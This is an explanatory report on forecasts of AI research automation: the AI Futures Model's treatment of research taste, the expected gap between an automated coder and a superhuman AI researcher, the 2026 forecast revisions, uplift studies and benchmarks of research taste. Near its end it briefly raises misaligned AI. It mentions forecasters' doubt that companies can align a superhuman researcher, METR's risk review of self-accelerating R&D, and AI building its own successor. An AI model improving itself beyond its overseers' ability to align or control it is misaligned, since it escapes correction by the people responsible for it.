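An AI with the taste of the median researcher would raise the company's average taste by only 12 per cent, because it would replace only the weaker half of the staff. Most of the benefit comes as the AI overtakes the best researchers. So early in the gap between automated coding and automated research taste, research speeds up mainly because of coding, and the researchers with the best taste still choose the most valuable experiments.

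The last row is the superintelligent AI researcher, the milestone after SAR. The AI Futures Project defines it as an AI whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that good, so the project asks readers to imagine drawing researchers from many parallel Earths.

The developers also surveyed 12 people about differences in taste. The answers implied that one standard deviation was worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The ratio was 1.01 assuming the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 assuming 100. This supports a constant factor per deviation within the human range, though 12 opinions are weak support, as one of the developers stressed.

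### The automated coder's taste on arrival

If the AC's research taste already matched that of a researcher two standard deviations above the median, it would have only about a third of the way left to reach SAR. An AC that started one standard deviation below the median would have about four times as far to go.

Kokotajlo checked this part of the model against his own expectations. He looked for the point where AI makes coding 10 times faster, which in the model takes about 100 times as much coding labour. With his settings, the model reaches that point in May 2030, when AI has the research taste of the median researcher at an AI company. "Sounds about right to me," he wrote in a footnote to the AI Futures Project's announcement. The AC arrives in 2029 with the same settings, so its taste must be below the median. That fits the 25th percentile that Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed for the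 first SC.

The check matters to Kokotajlo because he would rather forecast from measurements of how much AI speeds up coding than from time horizons, and he would then need a way to estimate research taste from coding speedup. He guesses that taste should be improving noticeably by the time autonomous agents make coding 10 or 100 times faster. He trusts this more than guessing how well an AI with a given time horizon would select experiments. But he was comparing the model with his intuition rather than measurements, so the agreement mainly shows that the model reflects what he already believed.

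### How fast taste improves

The developers call the remaining quantity the taste slope, which is the number of standard deviations by which AI's taste improves for a given increase in effective compute. Lifland told AXRP that the most important parameter for a fast intelligence explosion is how quickly AI gains taste as it becomes more capable, and that essentially nobody had studied it publicly.

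Without direct measurements, the AI Futures Project used other skills in which AI has already moved through the human range. Suppose a program played a board game as well as the median competitor, and later programs with 1,000 times as much effective compute matched the best of 1,000 competitors. The programs would have improved by 3.1 standard deviations over three tenfold increases in compute, or about one standard deviation per tenfold increase. The project combined similar evidence from a variety of tasks and applied the result to research taste.

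Such an average has a selection problem because it can include only skills that AI has already acquired, at least partly, and AI probably acquired the easier ones first. Many of those skills also have quick, reliable scores, which research taste lacks, so a slope based on games or exams may be too steep. A company that already had an AC might partly offset this by putting its whole effort into training taste, since no company had focused that way on the other skills when AI learned them.

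In Lifland's median case, the project's figures imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies AI's research taste by 10^0.248, or about 1.8, which is 1.35 standard deviations on the taste scale. Improving by one standard deviation therefore takes about 5.5 times as much effective compute, and going from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's takes about 200 times as much.

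Lifland's median slope was 2.1 before he revised it in August 2026. Kwa's summary describes the slope as the gain in standard deviations for each doubling of effective compute, but the 2.1 can't be measured per doubling. At that rate, AI would go from the median to the top of the human range with less than three times the effective compute, not 200 times. The figures are consistent if 2.1 standard deviations is the gain from a roughly 35-fold increase in effective compute, which may be what the developers count as a year of progress.

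### How long the gap lasts

Lifland told AXRP that his median estimate was about 1.25 years from the AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and two years from the AC to superintelligence. In the model, TED-AI requires at least as much research skill as a SAR, so his median gap from the AC to the SAR should be no more than about 1.25 years. His two estimates are overall views, not direct results of the simulation.

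His median dates were 2032 for the AC and 2035 for TED-AI, but the three years between them are not his median wait from one to the other. For example, suppose there are three equally likely futures. The AC arrives in 2030, 2032 or 2036, and TED-AI follows after one, three or one years, in 2031, 2035 or 2037. The median dates are 2032 and 2035, but the median wait is one year.

The gap could also be much longer. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the AC within three years, and a 30 per cent chance that it would follow within one, according to the AI Futures Project. The simulation with his parameters gave 43 and 26 per cent. He went higher mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, and because a company with abundant labour could switch to research that needs less compute. A SAR would come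 before superintelligence, so his figures imply at least a 60 per cent chance that the gap between the AC and the SAR is under three years. On AXRP he put his 80th percentile for the time from the AC to superintelligence at ten years or a little more.

A rough calculation gives a similar length for the gap. Suppose the AC arrives with the taste of the median researcher and needs 200 times as much effective compute to become a SAR. In Kwa's inputs to a simpler forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), algorithms improve by a factor of 5 each year and compute grows by a factor of 2.6, so effective compute grows by a factor of 13. At that rate, a 200-fold increase takes about two years.

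| Speed of algorithmic progress after the AC | Time to a 200-fold increase |
|---|---|
| Same as in early 2026 | 2.1 years |
| 2 times faster | 1.3 years |
| 3.5 times faster | 0.8 years |

Improvements would become harder to find, but better taste would make up for most of that. An AC with below-median taste would need longer, as would a company whose chip supply grew more slowly. The two models may also measure algorithmic progress differently, so the calculation can only suggest that the gap is closer to a year than to AI 2027's four months.

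In the model, a late AC tends to be followed by a long gap before superintelligence, as Lifland expected and Kokotajlo doubted. One of the developers tested this in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* by delaying the AC until about 2040 in two ways. Superintelligence followed about 4.2 years later in both cases, compared with 2.7 years in Kwa's earlier run. The developer thought the main reason was that compute would be growing more slowly by then.

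### When better taste is enough by itself

Once AI does all the research, better taste leads to better algorithms, which lead to AI with even better taste. The developers ask whether this loop could keep speeding up progress without new chips or better coding. They call the result a taste-only singularity if each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before.

The answer depends on two numbers. In Lifland's median case, making software 10 times more efficient takes 10^0.315 times as much total research, counting everything the field has done so far. The same tenfold gain raises AI's taste by 10^0.248. To double AI's taste, total research therefore has to grow by a factor of

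2^(0.315/0.248) ≈ 2.4.

After each doubling of taste, the company does research twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 2.4 times as much research. So each doubling takes

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the last. If the first takes 10 months, the next three take about 12, 14.5 and 17.5 months. Progress slows down, although not by much.

AI 2027 implied a factor between 0.64 and 0.78 instead of 1.2. At 0.7, a first doubling of 10 months would be followed by doublings of 7, 4.9 and 3.4 months. An endless series of such doublings would take less than three years, so only the limits of intelligence would stop the acceleration.

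Small changes in the inputs can turn a slowdown into an acceleration. Successive doublings got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, and in 17 per cent the acceleration was at least as strong as in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change since AI 2027 to its new estimate of how fast taste improves. That estimate comes from AI's record on other skills, so the selection problem affects it too. Correcting for the problem would make a taste-only singularity less likely.

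Progress can still accelerate even if better taste alone isn't enough. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that gains in taste add to gains in speed, coordination, coding and the number of AI copies, and that together they might be enough. In the AI Futures Model, growing compute also helps. According to Kwa's summary, many simulations without a taste-only singularity still reached superintelligence quickly, and the median one took five years from the AC.

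During the gap, this feedback is weaker than the formula implies, because people still make some of the choices and an AI near the median barely changes the company's average taste. The feedback becomes strong only as AI overtakes the best researchers.

### Kwa's doubts and a simpler model

Kwa questioned whether the scale works outside the human range. He had no idea whether someone nine deviations above the median would really have

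3.7^(9/3) ≈ 50

times better research ideas. No survey can answer this, because nobody has worked with such a researcher. One of the developers replied that the full model also has limits on taste, so taste grows more slowly than the formula implies at very high levels. The problem is more serious for forecasts of superintelligence than for the length of the gap, since an AC on its way to becoming a SAR stays mostly within the range of human skill.

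Kwa doubted the way the model combines people's taste, which directly affects the gap. In a company of 1,000 researchers, each of the best three counts as 3.7 ordinary people in the model, so together they contribute only about 1 per cent of the total. Kwa thought they add more, because they can set the direction for everyone else. If he is right, an AI with good but not exceptional taste would help even less than the 12 per cent calculated above, and an AI that matched the best three would help much more. Progress would be slower early in the gap, and the end would come more suddenly. The developer answered that the team had planned to change the averaging but ran out of time, and that the model also leaves out how people and AI might complement each other's taste.

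Kwa also suggested that coding and research taste might be two ends of one range, from small tasks to large ones. An engineer who decides how to structure a program over the next week is already planning, and a scientist who plans a year of experiments is doing something similar on a larger scale. Kwa built his own model on this idea, with 8 parameters compared to the AI Futures Model's 33. It treats early research taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding. It leaves out taste beyond that level, so Kwa does not use it to forecast what happens after a SAR.

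In Kwa's model, as in Davidson's, people put all their time into the research tasks that AI can't yet do. The automated share of tasks, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 1. Kwa estimated that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. His median date for 99 per cent automation is in the second half of 2032. He offers this as a forecast of the AC or the SAR, without separating them.

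The final stretch of automation can still be long when research is treated as one continuous range. With Kwa's inputs, going from 90 to 99 per cent automation requires 37 to 24,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that takes 1.4 to 3.9 years, before any further acceleration. If the last tenth of tasks consists mostly of choosing and interpreting experiments, this stretch resembles the gap between automated coding and automated research taste, and it is at least as long as Lifland's median. However, Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions and based most of his inputs on educated guesses.

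### Taste as accumulated experience

In the AI Futures Model, taste depends on effective compute, not on how many experiments an AI has learned from. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* thought this treated taste too much as a general ability. The commenter described taste as a learned sense of which experiments are likely to be informative, and said that people acquire it by running experiments, watching others run them or reading about them, and that it loses value as research moves on to new methods and larger models.

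A researcher might have learned from hundreds of small training runs that a certain change to the data never helps. If the change begins to help in models 1,000 times larger, this experience becomes misleading. An AI could get a good start by reading every paper and interviewing every scientist at the company, but it would need new experience to keep up as the research advanced.

On this view, an AC would affect the gap in two opposing ways. It would run more experiments, so AI could learn taste faster, but it would also speed up progress, so experience would go out of date sooner. The outcome depends on how much an AI learns from each experiment and how far its experience carries over to larger models. The AI Futures Model has no separate input for either.

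The objection is serious for Stage 2, because companies would have to learn at the frontier just when it was moving fastest. But it doesn't clearly imply a longer gap. Human researchers' experience would also go out of date, and an AI that watched every experiment in the company could learn from far more of them than any one person could.

### The August 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project updated the model in August 2026 in two ways that affect the gap. The forecasters reconsidered their taste parameters after seeing early results from an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, and the developers added the time it takes to train a new AI.

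Lifland raised his median slope from 2.1 to 2.3, and the multiplier between the median and best researchers from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's developers, published his parameters for the first time. Kokotajlo kept his because his slope was already higher than Lifland's and Halstead's. The last two columns below show results recalculated with the December formula. Only the slope and the multiplier change, and the calculation assumes that Lifland's median case in December used a slope of 2.1 and a multiplier of 3.7.

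| Forecaster | Slope | Multiplier | Extra effective compute from median to best researcher | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the revision | 2.1 | 3.7 | About 200 times | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | About 120 times | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | About 60 times | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | About 40 times | 0.89 |

Lifland's revision moves the median case most of the way to the point where taste could sustain its own acceleration, and Halstead's and Kokotajlo's values are past it. The three work on the same model with much the same evidence, so the spread in their values shows how much the answer still depends on judgment about a single slope. The differences matter less for the gap, because at 13-fold growth per year, a 200-fold increase takes about two years and a 40-fold increase about a year and a half.

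The other change makes very short gaps less likely. In the December version, a better algorithm improved the company's AI immediately. In reality, the company has to train a new AI with the algorithm to get better taste or coding. The developers now simulate the leading AI's training run, and they report that this made progress after the AC somewhat slower.

If an AC discovers a method good enough to produce a SAR in its first week, and the training run takes three months, the gap is at least three months, however fast the AC writes code. If the company needs two consecutive runs of that length, the gap is at least six months, which is longer than AI 2027's median. A company could shorten the delay by updating an existing AI instead of training a new one from scratch, but only if the new method allows it.

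Halstead suspected that the model still leaves out other delays of this kind in real research. To allow for them, he added to his own forecast a 25 per cent chance that the time from the AC to TED-AI has a minimum of six months. He also shortened some of the longest simulations, because the model doesn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up the design and production of chips.

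## 2026: forecasts for coding move earlier

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in the year after it published the AI Futures Model, each time moving the milestones earlier. A forecaster's median here is the date by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of having been reached.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 to 2030 (range across the *AI 2027* authors) | 2030 |
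| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | Slightly earlier than in April | Slightly earlier than in April |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Because an AC is easier to build than an SC, the December 2025 forecasts were a bigger delay than the change in dates suggests. Lifland had expected an SC in 2030, and eight months later he expected an AC in 2032. His April 2026 forecast, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reversed most of that delay.

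The November forecast is for the SAR, but a SAR can also replace a company's coders, so anyone who expects a SAR in 2027 must also expect an AC by then. This was a sharp change for Lifland, who had written in August that 2030 looked like a better forecast for the SC than December 2028, the date his 2025 model had produced. The AI Futures Project published his reasons for again setting his AC date later than the model's.

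### Longer tasks

The April revision was based mainly on METR's time horizons. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months. After METR updated its tasks and tested several new models, Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

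Kokotajlo also lowered the bar for an AC. He had thought it would need to succeed on 80 per cent of tasks that take a skilled person three years. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced the three years to one. The lower bar requires 1.6 fewer doublings, which moves his forecast about six months earlier.

Even with these changes, a steady doubling rate would not lead to Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter calculated that if the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 125 days, it would reach one month in February 2029. Reaching one year would take another 3.6 doublings, until about May 2030. Kokotajlo's date was nearly two years earlier because he expected the doublings to speed up. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people disagree strongly about this, and that there may be no finite horizon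 that corresponds to an AC.

Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 per cent horizon is around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check as on METR's tasks, but only a third to a half as long on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies. An AI with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage 200-hour tasks that are easy to check, but only three- to five-hour tasks in ordinary company work.

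Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the ordinary work is a better guide. He says OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on its own research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. If he is right, forecasts based on benchmarks predict the AC too early. AI has advanced furthest on the kinds of task that are easiest to check, which also supports the original reason for putting coding first.

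### Trials and staff surveys

By August the AI Futures Project gave more weight to coding uplift. METR has tried to measure this uplift with randomised trials. In one published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, an uplift of about 0.84, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster.

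A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Suppose half of all developers work twice as fast with AI and the other half work 1.1 times as fast. If everyone in the faster half stays away because they don't want to do some of their work without AI, the trial will find an uplift of 1.1, although the true figure for the whole group is about 1.4.

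Anthropic's staff surveys gave much higher numbers. In September 2025, staff chosen from the 30 heaviest users of the company's coding tool gave a median answer of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, the geometric mean for Claude Mythos Preview was 4. The surveys used different averages, and the respondents may not have been comparable.

The forecasters track uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Between the two surveys, this quantity rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. But Mythos Preview was further ahead than Anthropic's long-term trend would predict. After correcting for this, the forecasters got a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

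They expect staff to overestimate their uplift, but argue that the doubling time is still informative unless the bias is growing. That depends on the form the bias takes. If staff report twice the true gain (the uplift minus 1), the gain still grew 12-fold. If they instead inflate the whole uplift by a fifth, the true values are 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain grew 56-fold. A small error in the first survey greatly changes the estimated growth because the reported uplift was so close to 1.

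Anthropic staff reported twelvefold productivity in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these polls little weight. It noted that staff had put little effort into their answers and that faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

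### The uplift calculation

The project's simplest forecast assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a constant rate until it reaches the level of an AC. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift in August 2026 was 2, that the doubling time was 5 months and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20:

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 5 × 4.2 ≈ 21 months.

Uplift would rise from 3 in January 2027 to 5 in June and 9 in November, then to 17 in April 2028 and 20 in May.

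His starting value lies between the results of METR's trials and Anthropic's surveys. He treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound and also considered a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI made research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive. He chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. The next table shows the effect of changing one of his inputs at a time.

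| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months until the AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, as in Anthropic's April survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2, the top of METR's range | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, the bottom of METR's range | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An AC corresponds to an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 | September 2028 |

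The level that counts as an AC has little effect on the forecast date, because growth is so fast by then. Today's uplift has a much larger effect, and the available measurements of it give dates more than two and a half years apart.

A commenter on the August update objected that uplift alone can't show that a company could do without human coders, because a company with none would produce nothing even if AI made human coders 20 times faster. In the full model, AI eventually learns every coding task, so a high uplift and an AC arrive together. In reality, uplift could pass 20 while some small but essential part of coding still needed people. Brendan Halstead suspected that AI's reliability and alignment might lag. He gave a 60 per cent chance of an AC by January 2030, although the model gave him 70 per cent.

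The forecasters also based forecasts on time horizons and on the leading AI company's revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the same people chose all the inputs and all three methods depend on how fast AI capabilities grow in general. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

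Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. The scenario allowed 1.75 years from its publication to the coding milestone. At 75 per cent of the pace, that would take 2.3 years, until mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his AC date only one month earlier because of this. AI's effect on the speed of research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures were.

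### METR's report and the November revision

METR's report on Anthropic reversed that last finding. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Starting from METR's benchmark figure of 1.9, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives 1.7. *AI 2027* has this much acceleration five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of this much acceleration by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent.

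For overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast, software research has to speed up by more than that. If half of normal progress comes from bigger training runs, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in 2025, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of the SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
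| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per unit of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software progress can sustain its own acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only simulations from the AI Futures Model with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

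February 2027 is the least reliable of these dates. It comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model, so the model may be wrong in other ways. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The date also moves later if the simulations must match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May.

The estimate of 1.7 is uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's figure for the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80 per cent of that smaller acceleration, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.3. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so this would be at the top of Greenblatt's range. The benchmark tasks are also easy to check, so the results are better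 evidence about the AC than about the SAR.

Mowshowitz found the report unsurprising and thought others should have changed their forecasts months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

### Whether the gap changed

In April, the medians for both the AC and TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. Lifland's two medians remained about three years apart, as they had been in December. Faster progress in coding had led him to expect the AC sooner, but had barely changed his view of how long TED-AI would take after that. Kokotajlo made small changes that shortened his forecast for the period after the AC.

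In the discussion of the April update, Greenblatt gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research and a 25 per cent chance of it by mid-2028. He first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After thinking more carefully, he wrote that he was close to Lifland on both milestones but expected the AC somewhat sooner and TED-AI somewhat later, which implied a longer wait between them than Lifland's forecast did. He added that his views weren't very stable.

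Another commenter pointed out that Greenblatt had moved his forecast for full automation two years earlier since August 2025, while the trend in time horizons justified a shift of only about six months. Greenblatt replied that he now expected AI to speed up research more and the growth in time horizons to accelerate sooner. His forecast therefore changed largely because of AI's expected effect on the pace of research, which also affects the gap.

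The November forecast leaves little time between an AC and a SAR. If no company had an AC in early November 2026 and a SAR arrives in 2027, the gap must be shorter than 14 months, though any gap from zero up to that limit would fit the forecast. People were still essential at Anthropic in October, where METR found that research advanced mainly through staff using AI as an assistant.

A more specific reason to expect a shorter gap is that, in the typical simulation that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. In the December version of the model, with Kokotajlo's settings, the AC arrived before AI reached that level, so an AC may now start closer to a SAR. This is an inference from the model, and direct tests of taste are a better check.

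### What the companies report

| Source | Milestone or measure | Date | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks of a few days | Claimed in September 2026 | Direct the work and set research priorities |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | Goal for March 2028 | Unclear, but the AI would need to choose some of its own work |
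| Anthropic | Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1 per cent in February 2026, 26 per cent in August | Supervise |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | AI that could build its own successor | More than 60 per cent likely by the end of 2028, as of May 2026 | Nothing |

OpenAI's intern mostly carries out other people's research ideas, so it is closer to an AC than to a SAR. Anthropic's measure is harder to place because an AI that leads a project must make some decisions, but a person could still have chosen the project.

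OpenAI itself judged that it had built the intern, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, but its public statements were sometimes less optimistic than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

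Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, argued that AI could already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it was unclear how much of the research it could do. His examples fit this division. One task was to make a small language model's training code run as fast as possible. A person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic's models achieved a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. In another test, AI agents fine-tuned small models to do better on benchmarks. The best agents' models scored 25 to 28 per cent, while versions tuned by human researchers scored 51 per cent. Fine-tuning leaves many more choices open than speeding up code does, such as which data to use.

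Clark doubted that these choices need to be brilliant. He thought the field advances mostly by scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that an uncreative AI could do this too, if more slowly. If he is right, a company could hand over much of its research soon after the AC arrives, long before it has a SAR. In October he moved his own forecast earlier. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), he now thought AI was more likely to become able to fully improve itself in 2027 than in 2028, partly because of a new test of research taste.

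### Forecasts without a slowdown

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of the forecasters assumed they did not. The project now assumes no such slowdown when it gives dates, including in its November forecast.

Companies deliberately slowed down in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time until it had further safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President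 Trump did not.

Two weeks make little difference to a forecast of May 2028, but a long pause would make the forecast hard to grade. If training paused for six months and an AC arrived in November 2028, Kokotajlo's date might still have been about right.

Lifland and colleagues hope that their condition will not be met. They think companies are not on track to align a SAR, and they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

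## 2024–2026: tests of research taste in AI systems

Since 2024, researchers have tested parts of research taste directly. The results depend heavily on the standard each test uses for a good choice. On problems with a quick, reliable score, the best models of late 2026 choose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Models do worse than researchers at judging proposals. When models ran whole research projects in mid-2026, they handled the engineering but made poor research decisions.

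### Ideas on paper and in practice

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Researchers wrote new project ideas, and reviewers rated human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that the reviewers found the AI's ideas more novel.

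In a 2025 follow-up, researchers carried out ideas from the first study. Kanke writes that the AI's advantage disappeared, while Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *IdeaTaste* that it narrowed. By both accounts, the experts' ratings had favoured the AI more than the results did. This is a problem for any test that measures an AI's taste by experts' opinions of proposals.

Other studies check models' predictions against experimental results. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which of two research ideas would perform better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models on many such comparisons, drawn from public leaderboards where different papers report scores on the same benchmark.

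This skill would help a company decide which of two experiments to run first, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had suggested something similar as a training task. But in these questions, somebody else has chosen the problem, the benchmark and the two ideas. Both ideas also worked well enough to reach a leaderboard, so a model gets little practice at recognising ideas that fail.

### Predicting what other researchers will value

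The value of a research direction can take years to become clear, so some tests judge it by other researchers' later choices. *TastyBench* (2025), which Parv Mahajan and two co-authors posted on LessWrong, uses citations. They started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. A model read one-paragraph descriptions of two papers at a time, without their results, and recommended one of the projects. Mahajan and his co-authors ranked the papers from these choices and compared the ranking with how quickly each paper had gained citations in its first 15 months.

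Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, even when the prompt told them that only citations mattered. Longer descriptions barely helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often give away some of the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking (1 would be perfect). Mahajan and his co-authors treated 0.525 as a rough minimum for superhuman taste and concluded that the models didn't have it. But no human took the test, so nobody knows whether a good researcher would score above or below that minimum.

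Citations are also a weak proxy for taste. A paper may gain them because its authors are famous or had more computing power than their rivals, while a paper that saved other companies from a useless experiment might get few. The sample also contains only published papers, most of which report a success, so it can't show whether a model recognises a dead end.

A reader of *TastyBench* proposed a different test, which would have a model suggest new topics for a field and compare them with what the field publishes next. Zhong and colleagues ran this test with six language models, which wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI using only papers from 2025 or earlier. They then compared the proposals with what researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026.

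For each 2026 paper, a language model checked how much of the idea appeared in the closest AI proposals. It compared the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan, and rarer matches counted for more. By the same measure, a typical 2026 paper on machine learning systems shared only 13.6 per cent of its idea with the closest other papers by researchers. On average, the AI proposals matched the papers 18 per cent as much as other researchers' papers did.

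Zhong and colleagues found that the models matched people's problems and motivations far more often than their approaches and plans. This was nearly the reverse of what Owen's interviews had suggested, which was that turning a research direction into a list of experiments would be easier to automate than setting the direction. Having the models write up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap, so more attempts did not make up for poor taste at this stage.

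A proposal with no match could still be a good idea that people had overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals lower than the human papers, with the largest gap on expected success, and rated the unmatched proposals lowest.

In machine learning systems, when the agents could read one another's proposals, Meta's Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 scored 5.95 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 scored 2.32 per cent. This casts doubt on the matching score. The older model may have scored higher because its proposals were vaguer and therefore easier to match. At least four of the six models came from their developers' smaller, cheaper lines, so the results may understate what the strongest models can do.

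### Judging safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for empirical projects in answer to 45 questions, which were based mostly on real proposals from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal and scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

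Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs for which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer 77 per cent of the time.

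The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. The other models scored as low as 41 per cent, and with so few pairs, none of them did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 scored 48 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting, so longer reasoning improved its score.

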